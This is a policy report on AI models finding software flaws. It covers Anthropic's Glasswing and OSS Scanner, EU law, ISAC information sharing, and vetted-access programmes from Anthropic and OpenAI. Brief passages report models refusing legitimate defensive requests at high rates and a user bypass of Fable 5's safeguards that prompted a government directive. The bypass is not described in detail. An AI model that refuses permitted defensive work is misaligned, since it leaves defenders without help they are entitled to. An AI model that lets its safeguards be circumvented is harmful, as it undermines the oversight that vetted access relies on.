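The Defender Advantage Fund, also announced in August, offers $35 million in credits for using Claude. It supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for drafting and testing thousands of patches, but not for a maintainer to take a day off work to review them, so the fund only partly addresses what The Next Web (2026) called "the real bottleneck". The redesign grants may prove more valuable than the rest, because a project that eliminates a class of flaw has no reports of that kind left to review. Anthropic is beginning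 with a few large pilot grants, and it will take some time to see what they achieve.

Cash has been scarcer. Anthropic gave $4 million at the launch, with $2.5 million going to the open-source security bodies Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. AWS announced that it, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving Alpha-Omega another $12.5 million to help projects fix flaws more quickly. Both sums are small given that nearly every software company uses open-source software.

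Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to work around its shortage of human reviewers, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join the free service receive the model's reports without human review. After a first scan, the service rescans each project periodically for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed.

Early results from skipping the review are good. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, examined 97 findings rated high or critical from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process. Eleven were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation,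 whose encryption software protects much of the web, who called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm those at once. Anthropic concedes that the scanner can overstate severity or misread what a project is meant to protect against.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports, and acknowledges that many projects are "already overwhelmed". The service favours established projects with many users and normally turns away new ones. This is sensible, since sending more reports to exhausted volunteers would do harm, but the scanner therefore helps least where the backlog is worst. Unvalidated reports also carry no 90-day deadline, which relieves some of the pressure on maintainers but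 may leave a serious flaw open for longer.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has argued for more support for organizations that already do this work, such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, and for more openness from AI companies. It noted that two months after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic had published details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its dashboard. That complaint is a little unfair, because most of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. The case for supporting established organizations is stronger, because they know which maintainers are struggling, while an AI company scanning from outside mostly does not.

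Anthropic seems to have accepted much of the criticism. It wrote in June that it would move its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes. In October, when it launched a broader programme, the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Glasswing.

### Products that this route misses

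Old equipment is the clearest gap. Once a maker ends support, it usually stops writing patches, and it may no longer have the engineers or tools to build one. Some makers have gone out of business. Exceptions are rare. In May 2017, during the WannaCry ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals, Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP three years after ending support. A utility with a discontinued pump controller cannot count on a similar exception, so it has to isolate the device or replace it.

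Some equipment cannot be shut down long enough to install a patch, even when its maker has released one. A power station may be able to restart certain controllers only during planned maintenance, months apart, and its operator may have to wait for the plant's supplier to approve the update. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". For this equipment, better patches help mainly when they come with a workaround.

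Niche vendors are a more hopeful case. A company that sells control software to 300 water utilities would not meet Anthropic's test for most Glasswing partners, which is that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. It could still subscribe to Claude Security and scan its own code with Mythos 5. But it may not be willing to pay for this or have engineers to act on the results, and its customers may have no other supplier. OSS Scanner might find flaws in the open-source components it uses, but the vendor would still have to build each fix into its own product, as the makers of devices containing CODESYS had to.

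The researchers who stopped working on the Glasswing firms' code might fill some of this gap. In Mosk's data, they moved to other vendors, a category that ranges from Samsung and Siemens to website plugin developers. They probably chose software they could download and earn a reward for examining. An industrial controller that costs thousands of dollars, from a maker that offers no bounty, is not an obvious next target.

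### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Everything described so far depends on vendors choosing to look for flaws and fix them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, legally requires much of this from manufacturers that sell hardware or software in the EU, wherever they are based. It became law in December 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do. Severe incidents that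 affect a product's security trigger similar duties.

These rules also cover older products, which helps operators with equipment already installed. But they apply only once attackers have begun exploiting a flaw, so a vendor that uses an AI model to find 500 flaws that nobody has attacked does not have to report any of them to the authorities.

The duties to fix begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

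- remedy vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, generally free of charge
- keep a list of the software components in each product
- run a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about flaws they have fixed
- support each product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, will also have to report it to the component's maintainer and share the code for any fix it develops. This goes further than Glasswing's terms, which only permit such sharing. The requirement could help maintainers a good deal if large companies send them finished patches, but less if they send only more reports. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

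Volunteers who publish software non-commercially fall outside the Act. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects used commercially have lighter duties and face no fines. Lawmakers were right to spare them, since a legal deadline would not give an unpaid maintainer more time, but their decision leaves the open-source backlog to voluntary effort and funding.

The Act also leaves large gaps for hospitals and utilities. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the duty to fix unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. A utility that installed a pump controller in 2020 may run it until 2040 with no legal right to a patch. The five-year minimum support period is short for industrial equipment, although manufacturers must take a product's expected life into account when they set the actual period. The Act does not cover medical devices, such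 as hospital scanners, because separate EU regulations govern them.

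## Sharing findings through sector bodies and government

A water utility whose pump controller no longer gets patches can still use a workaround or watch for signs of an attack, but it needs someone to tell it about the problem in time. In the United States, operators get these warnings mainly from federal agencies and from ISACs, the member bodies through which organisations in one sector share security information.

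### How an ISAC works

ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which Bill Clinton issued in 1998. The plan was for companies to set up one national centre to gather their security information, pass it to a new FBI unit, and relay government information back to industry. Companies organised by industry instead, and by 2018 there were more than 20 ISACs. Sedenberg and Dempsey's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018) recounts this history, drawing on 16 interviews with security practitioners and experts. In 2015 Barack Obama encouraged a looser version for groups that don't fit a single industry. Some serve a region, such as Maryland, and others a trade, such as legal services.

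Most ISACs are nonprofits. Members usually pay dues, which fund analysts and a secure website or mailing list. In finance, larger firms pay more. Members also accept terms that limit what they may do with the information they receive.

Suppose a bank notices someone trying to break into its payment system from an internet address. It sends the address to its ISAC with a short description, and can ask the ISAC to leave its name off. An analyst checks whether other members have seen the same address, works out what the attacker seems to want, and writes an alert with recommended actions. Members block the address, and some write back that the attacker has tried them too. Security staff call a trace like this address an indicator of compromise. Other examples include file names and the digital fingerprints of malicious programs.

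The alert carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention for how widely recipients may share information. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Label | Who may see the information | A defensive finding that might carry it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | An unpatched flaw that the vendor has just confirmed |
| AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the receiving organisation who need to know | A workaround that would reveal where the flaw is |
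| AMBER | Those staff, and clients who need to know | A detection rule for an attack still under way |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A method of scanning for flaws |
| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Anyone | An advisory about a released patch |

Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin on what flaw-finding AI models mean for hospitals, carried the old WHITE label, so hospitals outside the ISAC could read it. The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT can matter a great deal to small operators. A security firm that monitors forty small utilities may warn all of them about an AMBER item, but it may not pass on an AMBER+STRICT item to them. The labels work only if people respect them, because an ISAC can expel a member that ignores one but cannot stop somebody from forwarding an email.

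### The case for sector bodies

ISAC leaders base their case for sharing mainly on trust. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported on three who spoke at the RSAC security conference. John Denning, the security chief of the financial sector's FS-ISAC, said trust becomes valuable through "converting trust into action", and that his ISAC focuses on advice members can implement. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC and chairs the National Council of ISACs, said members "have to see the value" in what others share.

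Trust matters because acting on a warning often means switching off something that works. An email from a stranger about a flaw in a login component looks much like an attempted fraud, and a sensible manager may delete it. The manager is more likely to act on a call from an analyst whose earlier warnings were right. The US Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), an audit for Congress, covered 21 organisations that share threat information, and 20 of them named strong relationships as something that helps.

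An ISAC's analysts also know what its members own. An engineer at a bank can establish that a specially built message bypasses a component's login, but somebody who knows power stations has to judge whether blocking the connection would leave the control room without readings. The analysts can also identify which products contain the component. In the invented example, the rural hospital would have learned from this that the advisory concerned its scanner.

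A central body also saves effort. If 200 organisations with access each had to find and warn 5,000 operators, they would have to maintain a million relationships. Sending the warnings through an ISAC would reduce that to 5,200.

Policy analysts add that government has to be involved. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the executive branch should act as a clearinghouse, setting priorities and sharing guidelines, and that Congress should pay for work by local utilities and small businesses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, is more concerned with the legal protections that let companies speak openly to officials. Its *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) says sharing has to work in both directions.

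### The financial and electricity ISACs

FS-ISAC is the usual example of an ISAC that works. It had 7,000 members in October 2017, including banks and credit unions of every size. Sedenberg and Dempsey trace its success partly to circumstances that other sectors would find hard to copy. Many of the first members had offices in New York, and their security staff already knew each other. Banks compete, but they also depend on each other to complete trades, so each has a direct interest in its rivals' security. FS-ISAC may also have brought in law enforcement successfully because it did so slowly, starting with officials members already knew.

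Anderson described a case from 2012, when hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic. They also mistook a small Midwestern bank for a large institution with the same name and "took them down hard". Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to the bank and helped it restart operations. The story shows how much goodwill the ISAC had built up, although Anderson is himself an ISAC leader. People working on site rescued the bank, and a warning alone might not have been enough.

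The electricity sector's E-ISAC is instead a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Utilities pay for it through the charges that fund NERC, so a small utility doesn't have to decide each year whether membership is worth the price. Utilities could easily be reluctant to admit problems to a division of their regulator, so NERC keeps E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff.

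E-ISAC also manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). Participating utilities place sensors on their networks. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory helps analyse the traffic, and the Department of Energy contributes its own intelligence about attackers. When the analysts find something malicious at one utility, they can look for it at the others. This suits operators with few security staff, since they don't have to recognise the attack themselves. But many smaller utilities still lack the service. Ball (2025), E-ISAC's chief executive, asked a House subcommittee to fund extending it to smaller utilities and to oil and gas companies.

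After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, E-ISAC and the SANS Institute, a security training company, published an analysis of each stage of the attack and of how a utility could have interrupted it. American utilities had not been hit, but the analysis gave their engineers lessons they could use. Supporters hope ISACs will do something similar with findings from AI models.

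### What GAO found

GAO's audit is the broadest review of how well this sharing works. GAO put open-ended questions about what helps and hinders sharing to 14 federal agencies and seven nonfederal bodies: E-ISAC, the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments, four councils of infrastructure companies, and one council of state and local governments. FS-ISAC was not included. GAO then counted how many organisations raised each point.

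| Obstacle to sharing | Federal agencies (of 14) | Nonfederal bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Information arrives late | 7 | 3 |
| Too little voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 |
| Information that recipients cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 |

In the fourth row, nine agencies complained that companies volunteer too little information, but none of the nonfederal bodies mentioned this. The nonfederal bodies complained mostly about money, secrecy, and information they couldn't use. Each side seems to think the other is holding back, and both may be right. The numbers are small, and because the questions were open-ended, an organisation that didn't mention an obstacle may still have faced it.

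The agencies used 11 methods of sharing, from briefings to sensors on companies' networks. CISA and the FBI served all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while the other 12 each dealt with their own. Nine of the 14 agencies worked with ISACs, but only five had formal agreements with them. The Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees water, was among those that relied on informal contact.

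The audit cannot show whether sharing prevented any attacks, because nobody had measured it. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity plan included eight information-sharing initiatives but no measures of their results. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had drawn up the plan, define some. The office accepted the finding but rejected the recommendation, saying it lacked the means to measure such things (Wiley Rein, 2023, *GAO Calls for Better Info-Sharing by ONCD and CISA After Cyberattacks*). That reason is weak for some kinds of information. For example, a week after an ISAC sends out a notice about a patch, it could ask its members whether they have installed the patch.

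CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which computers exchange indicators, shows that a channel can exist without being used much. Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees complained that connecting to it was technically difficult. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reported in 2024 that participation and the volume of indicators had both fallen steeply since 2020. A utility with no security staff was never likely to connect its own computers to the system, but the decline shows that better-equipped users were leaving too.

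### Why organisations hold back

Sharing suffers from free-riding, because the organisation that shares bears the cost and others receive most of the benefit. A company that thinks only of its own interest will share a finding if

B + R > C

where B is what the company gains when others are better protected, R is the value of what they send back because it shared, and C is the cost, including staff time, legal review, embarrassment and the risk of attracting attackers. Suppose C is $20,000, and B and R together are worth $5,000. The company keeps quiet. If its warning would have saved each of 500 other members $2,000, the sector loses $1 million of protection over a cost of $20,000.

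ISACs can change this calculation by letting members submit findings anonymously, which lowers C because outsiders cannot tell who had the problem. But anonymity can also lower R, since members may be less willing to share with people they cannot identify. Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others. FS-ISAC made sharing easier, and "when they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more".

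Restricted access makes free-riding harder to overcome. Two banks that monitor their networks can trade indicators on fairly equal terms. A Glasswing partner that warns a rural hospital about a flaw can expect little in return, because the hospital lacks access to the model and may not keep logs. The partner has to act out of goodwill or because it depends on the hospital. Pam Lindemoen, the security chief of the retail and hospitality ISAC, told the RSAC audience that for a large company in such a community "it's your duty to help the smaller teams". Many security professionals seem to agree, but if nobody enforces that duty, a busy company may drop it before its other work.

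Irrelevant findings can overwhelm the organizations that receive them. Between 7 April and 22 May, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or over 220 a day. If an ISAC had passed all of them on and a hospital's staff had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken about 37 staff hours a day. Most of the flaws would have concerned software that the hospital doesn't use. An ISAC must therefore discard nearly everything, and it needs to know which products its members run to choose well. Lindemoen worried that automated sharing would dilute the message until it became noise and members stopped trusting their ISACs.

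Government intelligence has often arrived too late to help. Some of it is classified, so recipients need security clearances and special facilities, and officials need time to prepare a version for people without clearance. Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that what the government shares is "outdated or otherwise not actionable". A week's delay mattered less when attackers needed months to exploit a flaw.

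Under the federal Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme, the government gave classified indicators to a handful of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which used them to protect many customers without telling the customers what they were blocking. A similar arrangement might work for some unpatched flaws, because a network provider can sometimes block an attack before the vendor has a patch. But CISA officials told GAO that they had stopped supplying new classified indicators during the Covid-19 pandemic and planned to retire the programme in fiscal year 2024 without replacing it.

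### The 2015 Act and the end of CIPAC

Companies told Congress for years that fear of lawsuits kept them from sharing threat information. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they follow the act's rules for sharing this information with each other or with the government. The act also exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests.

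The Act's definition of a "cyber threat indicator" includes security vulnerabilities, so a company can rely on the Act when it reports a flaw that an AI model has found but nobody has yet exploited. However, the Act doesn't require anyone to share, and it leaves existing contracts in force, so it would not have released Glasswing's partners from their original confidentiality terms.

Experts disagree about how much the Act has achieved. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that it had done little to improve sharing, because it dealt almost entirely with liability and neglected trust, incentives and the quality of the information. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, some of their interviewees were reluctant to share with any US agency, regardless of the formal rules. But industry groups have pressed hard to keep the Act, which suggests that at least their lawyers find it useful.

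The original ten-year term of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ended in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short extensions and lapses. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act had by then lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which also noted that experts consulted for a new GAO report on AI and cybersecurity wanted a long-term renewal.

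On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems now exploit flaws at machine speed, and that defenders need legal certainty to share information just as quickly. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists on attaching a free-speech provision aimed at CISA's past work on disinformation, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) also reported. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials want a simple extension.

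When the Act first lapsed, some companies said they would continue to share and others declined to answer, according to FDD. This evidence is thin, and companies with long-standing ISAC agreements may have barely noticed the lapse. The uncertainty probably matters more to an organisation considering sharing for the first time, because its lawyers would have to approve an arrangement whose legal protection might disappear within weeks.

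The end of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) shows the effect of losing legal protection more clearly than the debate about the 2015 Act does. Since 2006, companies and officials had discussed sensitive matters through CIPAC, which was exempt from the usual rules on open meetings and public records. After DHS abolished it in March 2025, oil and gas companies no longer knew what they could safely share, so they refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and cancelled a meeting.

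Replacing CIPAC took about 16 months. CISA set up the ANCHOR-CI framework in July 2026 to expand information sharing and coordination with industry, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) still described it as a proposal that month. Industry will probably judge ANCHOR-CI by whether it restores CIPAC's exemptions. In February, companies had no confirmation that the replacement would do so.

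### Whether unpatched flaws can travel the same way

Most of the record described so far concerns indicators, which are mainly what the organisations in Sedenberg and Dempsey's study exchange. If an attacker learns that a thousand banks have blocked an internet address, the attacker can switch to another, and the banks lose little. But a leaked flaw endangers every user of the product until the vendor issues a patch. A good record with indicators is therefore only weak evidence that ISACs can handle unpatched flaws.

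By August 2016, eight of the largest US banks had formed their own sharing group, one of a couple of dozen subgroups in or around FS-ISAC. Sedenberg and Dempsey see this as a trade-off between size and trust. Given this history, a bank that finds an unpatched flaw with a restricted model would probably tell such a group first. The group's members are also the banks most likely to have their own access to a model, while a small credit union might not hear about the flaw until the patch came out.

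Organising by industry also suits flaws less well than indicators. Attackers often target one industry at a time, but a flaw affects everyone who uses the product. The bank, the hospital and the water utility in the invented example would belong to three different ISACs. If the bank told only its own ISAC, the other two would not learn of the flaw. The ISACs can cooperate through a national council, and CISA can reach all 16 sectors, but each additional step takes time and involves more people.

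Other kinds of finding fit the existing channels much better. Once a flaw is public, an ISAC can tell its members which of their products contain it and which workaround is safe for their equipment. In December 2021, when attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used software library, the federal agencies and companies in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative gathered indicators of the attacks from infrastructure operators and passed them on. These channels can also be used to share detection rules and scanning methods, which are much less dangerous if they leak.

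What ISACs have publicly shared from Glasswing fits this pattern. FS-ISAC revised its advice to banks using lessons from members with access to frontier models. Its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* contains twelve groups of recommendations but does not identify specific flaws. FS-ISAC advises members to assume that attackers are already exploiting any flaw, to install patches within hours or days instead of weeks, and to fix internet-facing systems first. It also advises them to stop relying on severity scores alone and to remove equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

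This is sensible advice, and members got it without having to wait for any vendor. But much of it is written for large organisations. A credit union with two IT staff cannot easily build automated tests for every software change or keep a real-time inventory of all its systems and suppliers. A shorter version listing the first three things such a firm should do might protect more people.

The advisory also urges members to work with other institutions and suppliers to "develop and test remediations prior to vulnerability disclosures". FS-ISAC therefore sees a role for its members during an embargo, at least for those able to contribute.

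The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation that had been in Glasswing from the start, also offered to share its experience. FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026) announced a 6 August webinar on what the foundation had learned from scanning a large codebase with a small team. Small software vendors could probably apply these lessons more easily than the banks' advice.

There is no documented case of a Glasswing partner telling an ISAC about a specific unpatched flaw, or of an ISAC getting access to a Mythos model. Babu reported that partners have been free to share with industry bodies since May, so the terms no longer explain this absence. The lack of a public case doesn't prove much, though, because a member would normally label such a warning RED. An ISAC could also be among the members Anthropic added to Glasswing in June without naming them.

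Anthropic's plans do not visibly include ISACs. In October, it launched a programme to defend critical infrastructure. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists eleven partners, all of them consultancies, security firms or industrial suppliers. These companies can send engineers to a power plant, which most ISACs cannot, but a utility may have no existing relationship with any of them.

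OpenAI has taken a more direct route. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a pilot with MS-ISAC that gives a first group of local-government and water defenders access to Daybreak tools, along with training and practical help in checking findings and arranging repairs. The training and help suggest that OpenAI doesn't expect access alone to be enough. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months. It is the clearest case so far of an ISAC getting its members access to advanced AI for cyber defence.

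Another option is an ISAC devoted to AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one, led by DHS, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. In 2026, the existing ISACs' national council was considering a more modest step, a working group on AI. The working group may be better for small operators, since a new body would have to earn the trust that the established ISACs spent two decades building.

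### What the government passes on in 2026

CISA is the obvious agency to collect findings from every sector and share them with the others, but it got access to Mythos Preview late. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* on 17 June that the agency had received access about a week earlier, two months after Glasswing began, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

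An executive order in June also called for a voluntary framework for testing AI models. Developers would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). As publicly described, the framework does not include a step for sharing findings with operators. The details are hard to check because the administration would not release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

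The 30 days could still help operators. Officials could use a new model to scan widely used control software and warn its makers before anyone else could run the same scan. Thirty days would often be too short to build and install patches in industrial equipment, but it would be long enough to prepare workarounds.

CSIS reads the same order as beginning to outline a clearinghouse role for the government. On 14 July the administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It is supposed to use frontier models such as Mythos to give defenders in government and the private sector "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information", according to a news release quoted by S&P Global. If it succeeds, it would address two of the complaints GAO recorded in 2023, that information arrived late and that recipients couldn't act on it.

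A federal clearinghouse has an advantage over an ISAC when a flaw affects several sectors at once. It could receive the invented bank's report and alert the hospital's and the utility's sectors the same afternoon. But it would still need to learn which operators run the affected component, and someone would have to persuade a utility manager to switch off remote access based on a government message. ISACs are better placed to do both in sectors where most operators belong to one.

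## Giving many more defenders direct access

An ISAC can warn a water utility that a remote-access product has a dangerous flaw, but it can't know that a contractor left the utility's copy open to the internet, or that one password opens both the pump controls and the billing system. Supporters of direct access start from this problem. A vendor can fix a product once for all its customers, but each hospital connects dozens of products in its own way, often with small programs that an employee wrote years ago and that nobody outside the hospital is likely to scan.

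Direct access could also save time. A finding from elsewhere reaches an operator only after other people have verified, reported and published it, and attackers may then need less than a day to exploit it. In the invented example, the hospital's IT employee did not realise that an advisory concerned the scanner. With a capable model and a list of the files on the scanner's maintenance computer, the employee might have found the affected component within minutes.

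A little evidence comes from water systems. After attacks on American utilities, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access to its cyber models and technical help. It reports that teams reviewed their code and configurations, developed patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting water service. OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities or fixes were involved, and it is hard to tell what a utility could have done without that technical help.

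Operators can do some of this work with ordinary models. Anthropic lets any customer use its generally available models to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. But these models often refuse requests that resemble an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. A request to confirm that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether a hospital or a criminal sends it. Vetted-access programmes loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

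### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced a version with three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing detection rules, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
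| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

In June, Otto reported in CyberScoop that Anthropic was still ruling out a public release of Mythos-class models. Four months later, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use one and expect an answer in two days. Anthropic still prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding.

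A small hospital or utility could probably qualify for Defense Access. Anthropic lists critical infrastructure operators among the intended users and thinks this tier suits most of them. The applicant gives its business registration number, describes its security work and attests that staff log in with a second proof of identity. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must resist phishing, as a physical security key does. A hospital with two IT staff could meet these conditions in about a week.

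Such a hospital cannot get the higher tiers of access. For Red Team Access, an in-house team has to name its leader and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Operators outside the United States face another uncertainty, because Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic might therefore turn down a well-run hospital in some countries for reasons the hospital cannot change.

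Joining costs little. Anthropic described the programme as free in July, and its current guide mentions no fee, so a hospital pays for its subscription and usage. Pro subscribers need extra credits to use a Mythos model, while subscribers on the larger Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined. On a Team plan, approval covers every user, so a hospital cannot limit the looser safeguards to its IT staff.

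Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. For a utility, that data might include a map of its network and a list of its weak points. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would help large companies more than a utility with no cloud engineer.

Anthropic sets no minimum number of staff for Defense Access, but in practice a hospital needs someone who can gather the configuration files, judge whether a reported problem is real, and change the system without breaking it. One experienced administrator could do this part-time for a small office network. Medical equipment and pump controls also require people who know those machines.

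### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI widened access sooner. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, TechRound reported. OpenAI now offers this access through a larger programme called Daybreak, and by September thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it. One organisation can have several workspaces, so there may be fewer than 2,000 separate organisations, but probably still several times the 200 or so members that Glasswing had in June.

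Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced and potentially dangerous security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

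Blue therefore hardly changes the result for the most dangerous requests. A utility that wants to check its firewall rules or investigate a strange login should rarely need Red. A company that tests industrial equipment for a living may find Blue frustrating, but it is a more natural applicant for Red.

The newest model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), only organisations with Daybreak Red and a further approval can use it. They pay $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $100 per million that it writes, well above the price of the general GPT-6 models. Suppose a review of a hospital's scripts and configuration files requires the model to read 100 million tokens and write 5 million. It would cost

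100 × $20 + 5 × $100 = $2,500

A hospital using a general model through Blue would pay less. Staff time would probably cost it more than the model.

A small utility could qualify for Blue and might pay nothing at first. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. The funding starts in the United States and prioritises water systems and electric grid operators, among others. These operators can register their interest on OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme's main page, but registering does not guarantee them a place. Individual members have had to use hardware security keys since 1 September.

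If 200,000 recipients shared the billion dollars, each would get $5,000, enough for two reviews like the one above at GPT-6 Cyber's price. Two hundred thousand is the low end of Anthropic's estimate of how many need such tools, though far fewer will apply. OpenAI also wants the subsidised access used within six months, by about March 2027, but a utility's software will keep changing after that.

### The security leaders' appeal of June 2026

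On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. It blocked some high-risk cyber requests and routed them to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Within days a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter on 14 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the directive. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signatories included the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, the security chief of Zoom, a vice-president at Adobe and the founder of OSS-Fuzz, Google's tool for testing open-source software.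 The best-known signatories came from technology and security companies, so the letter is stronger evidence of what software makers wanted than of what rural hospitals need.

The signatories argued that the government had misjudged the danger. In their view, the bypass of Fable's safeguards that prompted the directive only let users review code for flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. They said users could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They described Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. They asked for future restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and go no further than safety requires.

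Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, objected that the letter contradicts itself. If other models are about as good, defenders lose little when the government withdraws this one, yet the letter called the loss dangerous. Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, also opposed the directive but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

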